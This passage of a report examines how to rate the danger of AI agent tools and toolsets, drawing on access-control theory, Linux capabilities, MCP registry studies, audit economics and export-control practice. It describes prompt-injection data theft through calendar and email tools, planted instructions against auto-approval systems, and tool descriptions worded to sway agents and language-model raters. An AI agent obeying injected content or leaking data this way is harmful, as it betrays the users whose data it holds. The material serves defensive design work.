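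A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command may first check that certain rights are present. It then carries out one or more of six basic operations, which add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

A command *leaks* a right if it puts that right into a cell that didn't already have it. The starting table is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Leaks aren't always bad, since any useful system lets people share files. To find the bad ones, the analyst first removes the trusted subjects, who could pass the right on but won't.

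Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether the starting table is safe. They did it by building a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape, out of access rights:

1. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and its rights over itself record the symbol written there.
2. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
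3. The commands change these rights just as the machine would change its tape. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.
4. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state.

Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever reach its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could also be used to answer that question, so it can't exist.

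The answer changes if the system is more restricted. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* summarises some of the later results. The table combines these with the results from 1976.

| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but probably too slowly to be useful |
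| No command deletes anything | No |
| No command deletes anything, and each checks for only one right | Yes |
| Only the take-grant rules apply | Yes, quickly |

The one-operation case is unrealistic, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the 1976 proof of how hard that case is, and corrected it. They also found a faulty step linking two versions of the safety question. Neither error affects the main theorem.

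The *take-grant model* draws the system as a graph, with arrows showing who has which rights over what. It has four rules. A subject with the "take" right over something can take any right that thing holds. A subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new items and remove rights. If the office assistant has the take right over a password store, and the store holds a right to the payroll records, the assistant can get into the payroll records.

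An algorithm can check whether somebody could obtain a right by looking for a suitable chain of take and grant arrows. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, even if subjects can create unlimited new items. It is fast because there are so few rules, but those rules can't express a condition such as "only after the manager approves".

Bishop also separates the transfer of rights from the flow of information, and the flow of information matters more for data theft. Under one of the information rules, a go-between that can read from one place and write to another can pass information from the first to the second without anyone gaining a new right. An assistant with read_calendar and send_email is such a go-between. A stranger who receives calendar details by email never gets the right to open the calendar, so checking rights alone would not reveal the leak.

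### What this means for a finite list of tools

The 1976 theorem doesn't show that toolsets are impossible to rate. Harrison and colleagues warned against reading it that way, since people can still prove that a particular system is safe or find algorithms for restricted kinds of system. Their proof depends on a system that can create new subjects without limit. The office assistant's five tools can form only 2⁵ = 32 toolsets, counting the empty one, so a rater could check them all.

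Forty tools can form more than a trillion toolsets, but a firm only needs to check the one it plans to use. Spera describes a standard procedure:

1. List the properties that the tools supply.
2. Find every rule whose conditions the list already meets.
3. Add the results of those rules to the list.
4. Repeat until nothing new appears, then look for forbidden outcomes.

For the calendar and email tools, the list starts with private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A rule for data theft requires these three conditions, so the check adds "data theft possible" to the list and the toolset fails. The checking time grows in proportion to the size of the list and the rules, so an ordinary computer could check a large toolset quickly.

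These combinations are common. In 42.6% of the multi-tool tasks that Spera examined from two public collections, at least one step depended on several others jointly. This figure does not measure how often the combinations are dangerous.

Under rules of this kind, adding a tool can create a danger but never remove one. Anyone who has approved a toolset can therefore drop a tool from it without a new review, unless that tool was a safeguard. A rating body could also publish the smallest dangerous combinations. For the office assistant, that list would start with run_shell alone, followed by read_calendar paired with send_email.

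The procedure finds only the dangers that somebody has written rules for. A toolset in which one tool's advice can be mistaken for permission would look safe until somebody added a rule about it.

A rating that assumes a fixed list of tools can also fail when the list changes. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that an application that accepts an MCP server usually accepts every tool the server offers, including tools it adds later. Software can repeat the check whenever the list changes, but a program that an agent writes with run_shell never appears on the list, so it doesn't trigger a new check. For tools that can make other tools, it seems better to assume the worst than to try to predict everything they could build.

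### Tools that contain other tools

A rater who assumes the worst would put run_shell in the top category, and most raters would probably put it there even without that assumption. With a command shell on the manager's computer, an agent could probably read the calendar, search the web and send email without the dedicated tools. A tool that controls a browser is similar, since many services can be used through a web page.

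Once a toolset includes run_shell, it gets the highest rating, and adding or removing narrower tools does not change that. Takashita (2026) argues in *Reachability, Not Observation* that removing an agent's named tools does not necessarily prevent it from producing the same effects if it still has a shell. Stein attributes the recent growth in the use of action tools to general-purpose ones that let agents operate a browser or a whole computer. If all of these get the top rating, a large share of the tools people use will look equally dangerous.

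The Linux operating system has a well-documented case of one category covering too much. Traditionally, a program that needed any special power ran as "root", with control of the whole machine. According to CS50's manual page *capabilities*, Linux has divided root's powers into separate units since version 2.2. Linux calls these units capabilities, though they are closer to what this report calls permissions. A program that only needs to set the clock can get the unit for that alone.

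When programmers add a sensitive feature to Linux, they choose which unit of privilege a program must have to use it. Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counted these choices in version 3.2. One of the 36 units, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, accounted for 451 of the 1,167 places where the code checked for a unit, or 39%. Excluding device drivers and code for less common processors, its share was 30%, up from 16% when the units were introduced.

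Kerrisk explains that nobody coordinated the choices and programmers had little guidance. A programmer who wasn't sure where a feature belonged would see a unit with "admin" in its name, think that system administrators would use the feature, and pick that unit. CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which Kerrisk called "the new root", came to cover so much that a malicious program holding it had several ways to acquire all the other powers.

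The article suggested clearer guidelines, regular statistics and moving some powers into other units, but progress was slow. In a 2019 comment on the *CAP_SYS_ADMIN* page of LWN, the Linux news site that had published the article, Kerrisk said the share had risen to just over 45%. Linux 5.8 later moved two groups of functions into their own units. The Arch Linux copy of the manual lists performance monitoring as one of them, and still describes CAP_SYS_ADMIN as "overloaded".

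Raters of agent tools who round doubtful cases up, as Iyer and Babu did, would fill their top tier in much the same way.

Dividing the top category isn't always an improvement. One reader of Kerrisk's article objected that forty powers that each lead to control of the whole machine are no better than one. Another preferred to leave new powers in CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which everybody knows is dangerous, because a programmer might otherwise slip one into a unit that people trust. Both are right about powers that lead to each other, because a split helps only if someone can hold one part without being able to get the rest.

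For a shell, the useful distinctions are in its surroundings. The same run_shell code could be installed in three ways:

| Where run_shell operates | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sealed machine with copies of customers' letters | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sealed machine with invented test files | No | No | No |

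A scale that rates the product would give all three the same mark. Only a rating of each installation can separate them.

### Rating something larger or smaller than a tool

The easiest way to rate a toolset is to give it the rating of its most dangerous tool. Export officials treat a kit of gun parts this way. Anyone can apply the rule without new information, but it misses tools that are dangerous only in combination, since two low-rated tools always make a low-rated toolset. A vendor could also get a lower rating by splitting one dangerous tool into several milder ones.

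Rating the toolset by its combined properties is more accurate and takes little extra work. The developer marks which of the three conditions each tool meets, and software checks which ones the toolset meets as a whole. Only 2³ = 8 results are possible, however many tools there are. Ordinary ratings can't be combined this way, because two "low" ratings don't show whether one tool reads private data and the other sends data out. MCP's current annotations are also insufficient, because none of them marks private data.

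However, a toolset rating applies only to that toolset and stops being valid when somebody adds a tool. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, email and a customer support system for everyday work. Developers can weigh the danger of each new connection, but people without technical training may not notice that they are increasing it. Many useful assistants would also meet all three conditions, so users could often act on the rating's warning only by giving something up.

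OpenAI now offers that choice through Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. The mode restricts network requests that could carry data out, without relying on a model's judgement, but untrusted content can still distort ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's head of security said that the mode reduces functionality somewhat and isn't meant for everyone.

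Session tracking avoids some of that loss by considering what the agent has done so far, not everything it could do. The application starts each session with no marks and adds them as the agent reads things:

| Moment in the session | Private data read? | Untrusted content read? | May the assistant email an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | Yes |
| After search_web | No | Yes | Yes |
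| After read_calendar | Yes | Yes | Only with approval |

The assistant keeps all its tools, and the application restricts send_email only when the other two conditions are met. The Model Context Protocol blog discusses this approach and notes that some of the draft annotations would supply the labels it needs. Under this approach, risk depends on the whole session, so a tool that searches a mailbox can't be rated safe or dangerous without knowing what else the agent has.

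Tracking requires software that monitors every call, and a single wrong label can defeat it. If the assistant saves notes from one session and reads them in the next, the application must also carry over the marks. The office assistant would face the restriction early in a session, because reading the calendar once sets both marks. The manager would then have to approve every email to an outsider for the rest of the session.

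Frequent approval requests are a weak safeguard. Willison reports on an experiment, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's system for checking actions without asking the user, would have blocked 89%.

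That result favours having software rate each call. *SafeToolBench* (2025) proposes doing so on nine dimensions, which cover the user's instruction, the tool, and how well the two fit together. The software rates the call before it runs, because most of the worst actions, such as money transfers, are irreversible. It can consider a payment's amount, recipient and purpose, and so allow a routine payment but block an unusual one.

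It is still fallible. If a check misses 11% of harmful calls independently, at least one of three harmful calls will get through about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³). In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and still prefers to keep dangerous combinations of data and tools away from agents.

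Rating calls also does nothing for a firm that is still deciding which tools to install.

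## How can a rating be gamed, and what makes gaming harder?

A firm that is still choosing its tools depends on other people's ratings. For most agent tools, the rating comes from the developer, who fills in the labels and writes the description. Developers usually gain from a low rating, and some others do too.

### Who gains from a low rating

A tool's label can determine how often users have to approve its actions. Anthropic tells developers who submit tools to its directory that Claude can run a read-only tool without asking each time but always asks before running a destructive one. Users probably prefer tools that interrupt them less, so a developer who wrongly labels a tool read-only may win users from a rival who labels a similar tool honestly.

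The firm that deploys the agent may not mind, because its office manager wants the invoices paid and every approval takes time. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 open-source applications that use MCP tools and found that 16 had no approval step by default. Some application and server developers spare their users a prompt by relying on the other side to request approval. One server for the mapping program QGIS, for example, skips its own confirmation because its developers assume that the application will ask.

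Marketplace operators want a large catalogue, and careful checks slow its growth. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, up from 16,548 39 days earlier. Few organisations could test about 195 new servers a day by hand. Anthropic automatically scans every submission to its own directory and lists it as a "Community" connector by default. Reviewers run each tool only if Anthropic moves the listing up to "Verified".

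A marketplace also has a reputation to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse tools that transfer money, so neither directory would list pay_invoice. The firm would have to get the tool elsewhere, without even the automatic scan.

### Labels that are missing or wrong

Missing labels are the easiest fault to count. Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random and tried once to start each. Of the 195 that worked, 194 offered tools; 72 of these labelled all of their tools and 122 labelled none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected tool lists from 4,838 remote servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counts which fields developers fill in when they register an MCP tool.

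| Source | Tools | Share with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | 1,856 | 82.5% |
| Afsar | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, all publishers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |

The last two rows differ so much because one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four labels on every one. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the presence of a label is weak evidence that anybody chose it. Well-known servers also give too favourable a picture. Afsar found that only 41.5% of tools in a hand-picked set had no labels.

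A false reassuring label is more serious than a missing one, which does no harm if the application assumes the worst. To find false labels, a researcher has to read the code. Yao and colleagues took 1,000 projects from the registry, used a program to pick out tools that might be destructive, and had two language models from different companies read the code of 366 of them. After a third model settled the disagreements, 269 tools counted as destructive. The researchers then paired each of these tools with 41 applications and developer kits. If all 41 asked for the user's approval before running any tool without a "safe" label, a destructive tool would still run without approval in 5.4% of the pairs, because it was labelled read-only or non-destructive. Including the destructive tools that the program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

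Some developers chose those labels honestly. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but MCP's guidance lets developers call a tool non-destructive if it only adds something. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require the destructive label for messages that nobody can take back, and Anthropic requires it for tools that "modify or delete data". The same send_email tool could therefore need different labels in different directories, and a dishonest developer who mislabels a tool can claim to have followed another definition.

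Labels may also become less accurate if more applications act on them, because more developers will then have a reason to mislabel their tools. In 39 of the 41 applications and kits, a destructive label made no difference to whether the user was asked, so a developer gained nothing there by leaving it off.

### Wording that sways the rater

Many raters work from a tool's description, which may not match the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the two for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It found mismatches in 9.9% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. In the paper's illustrative example, a tool described only as looking up the weather also saves the user's city in a history file and reports the query to an analytics service. A rater who saw only the description would have no reason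 to ask about privacy.

Most mismatches between a tool's description and its code don't hide danger. In the largest group, 35.4% of mismatches, the description includes features that the code lacks. Undeclared side effects are the main problem in about a quarter of cases, or roughly 470 tools. Shi and colleagues note that a mismatch can arise innocently, such as when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description.

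Whoever writes the question put to the rater can also halve the number of problems found without changing the tool. Shi and colleagues tested their model on 400 tools that people had also checked. When asked whether a tool's description and code were consistent, the model caught only 47% of the mismatches. When asked whether they were *inconsistent*, it caught all of them, but 21% of the mismatches it reported were false, up from 4%. Asking both questions and having the model reconsider when its answers differed worked best, catching 97% of mismatches with 4% of reports false.

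Irrelevant information can sway a model even when it has the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code had security flaws. They presented each piece with reassuring text and with alarming text, such as an attribution to a senior security engineer or to a junior developer. They then scored how far the verdicts shifted between the two versions. The average score was 33.2% when they changed how the task was described, 23.5% when they changed the result of an earlier check, and 18.4% when they changed the code author's reputation.

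Alarming text made the models more likely to flag any code, including sound code, without making them better at finding flaws. The models were also easier to sway on flaws that required reasoning about what the code means, which rating a tool's danger usually requires too. Shahriar and colleagues didn't test danger ratings, but there is no obvious reason why a model rating tools would be immune.

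Descriptions also affect which tool an agent picks. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offered models two tools that differed only in their descriptions. Certain edits to a description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use that tool more than ten times as often as the one with the original description. The study tried each pair in both orders, because the models also tended to pick whichever tool came first. These models are old, and choosing a tool is a different task from rating its danger. But agents and raters often read the same description, so a developer who writes it to attract agents may also influence the rater.

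### Splitting, later changes and the choice of rater

A developer can divide one dangerous function among several tools that each look mild, much as a chip maker might cut a controlled design into smaller chips. Splitting can also be legitimate. Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and write through a general-purpose request, and tells developers to separate the two. OpenAI requires a separate tool for each operation and bans general executors that would hide operations from review. These rules stop a developer from putting a dangerous operation behind a harmless name, but they don't show what the separate tools can do together, so the rater still needs to check the combined properties of the toolset.

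A developer can also change a tool after somebody has rated it. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry. Just over half had changed their description, software packages or internet address, and 40.6% had done so without changing any identifier that would alert a user. For 370 servers (4.2%), the name stayed the same while the address moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an application can tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of earlier tool definitions, so a change in what a tool does may leave no trace there.

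Descriptions change more slowly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that only 3.3% of servers had new description text after 30 days. Kraishan counted several kinds of change, over a longer period and only among servers with more than one version, so the two findings are compatible. A rater who checks only for new wording will therefore miss most changes.

Finally, a developer who can choose the rater can look for a lenient one. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three security scanners on ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills. Agreement between any two scanners was barely better than chance (kappa of at most 0.082). Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, all three flagged only 468. For almost 99% of the flagged skills, the publisher could therefore have pointed to a scanner that had not flagged the skill, though in some cases only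 because that scanner had returned no result.

The scanners' disagreements followed a pattern. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector did much better on skills that the registry considered merely suspicious. A publisher who knew what each scanner looks for would know which one was more likely to pass their skill.

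### What each countermeasure catches

Rating a tool by its observed behaviour deals with false labels and misleading descriptions, because the rater doesn't have to believe either. Yao and colleagues tested this by changing the confirmation code or labels of 20 tools, sometimes in ways that were hard to spot, and leaving four others alone. Both of their models correctly identified how all 24 tools asked for confirmation. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) goes further and presents software that writes a new description from the code, after removing comments and promotional words that might influence the model.

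This works less well for a remote server, whose code the rater often can't see. The rater can call the tool and watch what happens, but may never trigger the dangerous part. Behavioural measures can also be wrong. For example, invalid tool calls inflated the empowerment scores of confused agents.

**Cautious defaults** deal with missing labels. Yao and colleagues studied pairs that each matched a destructive tool with an application. Under the present defaults, 60.7% of these pairs had no enforced approval. Asking the user about every tool without a "safe" label would reduce that to 5.4%, but it would also add many unnecessary prompts. Among tools that the program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

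Such defaults also make a false "read-only" label more valuable, because the label removes the prompts. The defaults are still worth having, but the labels that switch them off need to be checked.

**Independent raters** keep developers from picking a favorable rater, provided that the marketplace assigns the raters and developers can't reject an unwelcome result. The marketplace then has to decide what to do when raters disagree. *After the Party* (2026) reports results from three scanners that all covered the same 61,990 skills. Restricting every skill with at least one flag would restrict 39% of them, while requiring flags from all three scanners would restrict only 0.7%. Neither rule is much use, and it would be better to give each scanner the kind of problem it is good at finding and send serious disagreements to a person.

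**Re-rating after changes** applies to tools that change after they are rated. For example, under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI regularly fetches each published server's tool definitions and compares them with the approved ones. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If a definition changes, users keep the old one until the new one passes. A developer who wants to move a server to a different host has to submit a new product, which addresses the kind of move that Kraishan found.

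OpenAI stores a tool's definition but not the server's code, and calls go to the live server. A developer could leave a calendar tool's definition unchanged and change what the server does with the entries. Comparing definitions wouldn't reveal that, so somebody has to retest the tool from time to time.

### When does misreporting pay?

**Random audits** and **penalties** can discourage every kind of gaming that an audit is able to detect. In a simple inspection model, a developer gains by misreporting when

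g > d × F

where *g* is the gain from the false rating, *d* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the penalty. The chance of getting caught is the share of tools that the marketplace audits multiplied by the chance that an audit spots the false label.

Suppose a false "read-only" label earns a developer an extra €2,000 a year. The table shows how large the penalty must be to make the false label unprofitable.

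| Tools audited each year | Audits that spot a false label | Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 45% | €4,400 |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | €22,000 |
| 10% | 47% | 4.7% | €43,000 |
| 2% | 90% | 1.8% | €111,000 |

In theory, a marketplace can make up for a low audit rate with a larger penalty. It can also improve the audits. The 47% in the third row is the share of mismatches that Shi and colleagues' model caught when they asked it the wrong question. Asking a better question would roughly halve the penalty needed at the same audit rate.

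The most obvious penalty is to remove all of a publisher's tools at once. If a publisher gains €80,000 a year by lying about 40 tools, the audit rate and accuracy in the last row give about a 52% chance (1 − 0.982⁴⁰) of catching at least one lie. Lying becomes unprofitable once the account is worth more than about €155,000 to the publisher, which is far less than the total of 40 separate penalties of €111,000 each.

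The threat of removal deters a publisher only if the publisher believes it, however. OpenAI warns that attempts to game its system may lead to removal, but a marketplace operator that wants volume may hesitate to remove its biggest supplier. In Trofimov and Novikov's survey, one publisher is behind 45% of the tools. Nothing suggests that it mislabels them, but if it did, removing it would nearly halve the catalogue.

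Penalties fail when the publisher has little to lose. Someone who publishes anonymously can abandon a banned account and open another. If replacing the account costs €50 in time and fees, then *F* is €50 whatever penalty the rules set, and *d* × *F* can never reach €2,000. Even auditing every tool after publication wouldn't deter this publisher if they had already collected the gain.

Checking tools before publication helps, because a publisher who gets caught then earns nothing. Lying pays only if

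(1 − d) × g > d × F

If a publisher gains €2,000 from a false label and pays €50 each time it is caught, the check would have to catch almost 98% of false labels to make lying unprofitable. If it caught 90%, the publisher would fail nine times on average before succeeding, paying €450 in penalties and making a profit of €1,550.

The marketplace could instead require a €5,000 deposit, which a publisher would lose for giving a tool a false label. The check would then need to catch only about 28% of false labels. But a deposit would drive away hobbyists, who probably write many of these tools. The median server in Kraishan's census had a single star on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like. Identity checks cost developers less, and OpenAI requires them of every publisher. These checks make a ban harder to escape, although a determined person could still publish through a friend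 or a new company.

Large penalties also hurt honest developers when audits are wrong. If audits wrongly condemn 5% of accurate labels, then at the 2% audit rate, each year one in every thousand accurately labelled tools would bring its developer a €111,000 penalty. Errors are a real risk, since only 56% of findings were right when Kraishan checked a sample from his own scanner by hand. A marketplace should therefore have a person confirm the result before it imposes a serious penalty, and let the developer appeal, as OpenAI does.

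Audits can target some tools more than others. In Shi and colleagues' survey, 8.3% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so it makes sense to check a publisher's other tools after finding one false label. Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding, so a silent change is another reasonable trigger for an audit. But some audits have to stay random, because a publisher who can work out which tools escape inspection faces a *d* of zero. Bharti also found that ranking servers by how often they had changed in the past left too many later changes unchecked.

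The model applies to people who weigh a gain against a penalty. If a developer misunderstands "open world", a clearer definition would do more good than a fine.

### What happened with app privacy labels

Phone apps have relied on self-declared labels for longer than agent tools have. Apple and Google both ask developers to state what personal data their apps collect. Developers have a reason to understate this, because an app loses demand when its label discloses sensitive data, according to research cited in *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023). The paper also cites a 66-week study of Apple's App Store. The number of labelled apps rose steadily over that period, but developers who had to add a label when they updated an app probably under-reported what it collected.

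Researchers have looked for false labels in two main ways. The easier one is to compare the label with the app's privacy policy. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) covers about 2.4 million apps on Google Play and 1.4 million on the App Store. Only 50.2% of the Google Play apps and 69.2% of the App Store apps had labels, and on Google Play at least 40% of apps had inconsistencies between the label and the policy. This method can check millions of apps, but the same developer is responsible for both documents, so an app with a false label and a matching false policy would pass.

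The other way to check a privacy label is to observe where the app sends data. *Lalaine* (2022) compares the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with their data flows. A developer can't pass this test by writing a better policy, but the test covered less than 1% as many App Store apps as the comparison of documents did. Raters of agent tools face the same choice between comparing many tools' descriptions with their labels and testing what a few tools do.

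There is less evidence about what reduces false labels. Making labels compulsory produced more of them, but the 66-week study gives no reason to think it made developers more truthful. OpenAI now requires an explicit yes or no for three MCP labels on every tool. This prevents missing labels, but a developer who is unsure now has to guess, whereas previously a cautious default would have applied. *Lalaine* also traces the causes of false labels and suggests better label designs and compliance rules, which still need testing.

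A tool registry could run that test cheaply if it audited tools at random from the start. If about 10% of labels were false, a sample of 400 tools would be enough to estimate that rate to within roughly three percentage points. Repeating the audit after a rule change could show whether developers were labeling their tools more accurately or only filling in more boxes.

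## Which parts of export control practice carry over to agent tools?

An audit can show that a label is false only if people agree on what the label means, and OpenAI and Anthropic already differ over "destructive". Export officials have decades of practice at writing definitions that strangers apply to their own products. Most of their methods suit agent tools, with some changes:

| Export control practice | Does it carry over? | Main change for agent tools |
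|---|---|---|
| Entries defined by technical features | Yes | Describe effects, not products |
| Notes that release harmless items | Yes | Rely on limits that outside software enforces |
| Catch-all rules | In part | Apply them to the firm that assembles the toolset |
| Self-classification, with rulings on request | Yes | Answer within days and publish the answers |
| Licences tied to user and end use | Only inside an organisation | The firm decides who may use a tool, and for what |
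| Record-keeping | Yes | Let software keep the records |
| Periodic revision | Yes | Revise more often and date every rating |

### Entries, release notes and catch-alls

An entry for agent tools should describe an effect that a rater can check, such as moving money or sending data to an address the agent chooses, because effects change more slowly than products. Stein counted 47 MCP servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. A single entry for tools that move money would have covered all of them, without the about 1,500 additions that a list of named products would have needed.

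A parameter, such as a sum of money, can separate serious cases from trivial ones. But run_shell has no obvious number to use, so its entry would have to use a yes-or-no test, such as whether the tool runs commands that its developer didn't choose in advance.

Broad entries need release notes that exempt some tools, because an entry for tools that move money would also cover one that pays pretend invoices from a test account. These notes should depend on facts about the installation rather than on the designer's intent, which is the test for drone brackets. For example, raters can check whether a shell runs on a sealed machine with invented files, or whether a bank rejects payments to unapproved recipients.

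Catch-all rules carry over less well. They depend on what an exporter knows about the buyer, and someone who publishes a free tool usually doesn't know who downloads it. They also depend on purpose, which a danger rating leaves out. But the firm that installs a tool knows what else its agent can use, so a catch-all rule could require the firm to treat a low-rated tool as high-rated when the agent's other tools make it dangerous. For example, read_calendar becomes dangerous when the agent also has send_email.

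### Classification, licences and records

Developers will have to classify most tools themselves, because nobody else has the staff. Official rulings on request would help with doubtful cases, but the US service that does this for exports is slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed 3,700 classification requests in fiscal year 2023 and took 201 days on average to respond, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. A tool developer might release several new versions in that time, so the ruling could be out of date when it arrived.

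Informal advice is a better model for most questions. Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. A tool registry could do the same and publish its answers, so that developers with similar tools wouldn't need to ask.

A US export licence covers particular goods for a particular buyer and use. In fiscal 2023, officials approved 85% of applications, returned 13% without action and denied 2%. Licensing may also prevent sales that these figures don't count, since exporters may not apply when they expect a refusal. A government could hardly license each use of an agent tool, but a firm can make the same kind of decision internally. For example, it could let the accounts department's agent use pay_invoice for electricity bills but not give the tool to the agent that answers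 customers' letters.

A firm could also copy the US programme for validated end users. BIS checks a foreign buyer once, and exporters can then ship approved items to that buyer without a separate licence for each shipment. There were 12 such buyers at the end of fiscal 2023, 11 in China and one in India. BIS can also revoke an authorisation, as it did in China in September 2025. A firm could likewise give a department that has passed a review standing permission to use a high-rated tool, and withdraw it after an incident.

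Record-keeping is the easiest practice to adopt, because agent software can log every call automatically. BIS has to send people to inspect exporters' files. Its munitions staff did 79 compliance reviews in fiscal 2023 and found no violations in 86% of them. A useful record for an agent tool would include the tool's version, its rating, the reasons for the rating, and the inputs and approval for each call. The log would contain private data, so the firm would have to protect it and eventually delete it.

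Governments typically revise control lists about once a year, which is too slow for agent tools. Each rating should have the date of the definitions behind it, so a buyer can tell whether "low" is based on this year's standards or those of two years ago.

### A draft entry for pay_invoice

The entry below is only an illustration. No government, company or standards body uses it, and the €1,000 limit is arbitrary.

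PAY-1, an illustrative entry for tools that move money, has a parameter, a release note and a catch-all. The parameter covers an installed payment tool if more than €1,000 could leave the accounts it draws on within any 24 hours, including through other tools and agents that share those accounts. A limit on payments counts only if a bank or other outside software enforces it and the agent cannot change it. The release note excludes tools that only draft payments for a person to send, and tools that can pay only recipients whom a person has approved through a separate system that the agent cannot access. The catch-all covers any other tool if the firm that installs it knows, or has been warned by its bank or supplier, that the agent could use the tool to exceed the €1,000 threshold.

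Suppose the office manager's firm has €3 million in its account. If the bank sets no limit, pay_invoice could move all of it in a day, so the entry covers the tool. Capping each payment at €500 wouldn't change that, because the assistant could make three payments in a day. A bank limit of €900 a day would take the tool out of the entry.

But the assistant also has run_shell. If the manager's computer stores the password for a second account that has no limit, the assistant could use run_shell to pay from that account through the bank's website. Once the firm knows about the password, the catch-all covers run_shell, even though nobody would call it a payment tool.

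The draft adds payments together, applying the lesson from linked computers, and counts the largest possible total, as the missile rules do. Unlike the missile rules, it accepts a limit enforced by outside software, because the bank keeps control of that software.

Two raters who can see the bank's settings should reach the same total. That would improve on Stein's payment scale, where trained raters often disagreed. They are less certain to agree about the release note, because they might differ over whether a system is really separate.

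The entry has other weaknesses. A developer can't apply it before somebody installs the tool, because the answer depends on the account. Published payment tools would therefore have to count as covered until an installer showed otherwise. An agent could also lose €999 a day, or about €365,000 a year, while staying under the limit. A second, monthly limit would reduce that loss. Losing €1,000 could also ruin one household but would hardly affect a supermarket chain. Setting the limit as a share of the owner's wealth would be fairer, but raters would have to agree on how wealthy the owner is.

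### What tools lack

Export officials can rely on a border, physical goods, identifiable exporters and a government that punishes violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that in fiscal 2025 it made 705 detentions and 232 seizures, and completed 1,840 checks on end users in 73 countries. Its investigations led to the convictions of 65 people and companies.

An agent tool is usually code or a remote service. Anyone can copy the code at almost no cost, and there is no shipment to stop. The developer may use a pseudonym or live in a country that ignores the rules.

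Even physical goods get past export controls. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Software would be far easier to smuggle than servers, so a ban on exporting or publishing a dangerous tool would probably only stop people who were willing to comply.

Some private companies can partly fill the gap. A directory operator can refuse to list a tool, a bank can block a payment, and a cloud provider can close an account. Each controls something that developers or agents need, but only within its own service.

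### Could officials rate every tool?

Stein's count of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, an average of about 13,000 new tools a month. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, reports 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers in May 2026. Cohere combined seven public directories, while Stein used GitHub and one registry and left out servers with no stars, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure three months' growth. Neither count includes tools that companies build for themselves and never publish.

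Governments handle far fewer cases. The table combines the two US annual reports with figures from the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*.

| Type of case | Number a year | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| US classification requests, fiscal 2023 | 3,700 | 201 days on average |
| US licence applications, fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days on average |
| US licence applications, 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days on average |
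| UK decisions on standard individual licences, 2025 | 10,921 | In early 2026, 66% within 20 working days on one of two systems |

The official averages may not match what exporters experience. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by a Washington think tank, reports much longer waits than the 38-day average, though its sample leaned towards semiconductor exports. According to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, delays are partly due to the Commerce Department losing roughly 20% of its staff. BIS points out that 62 days is well within the 90-day legal benchmark, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025.

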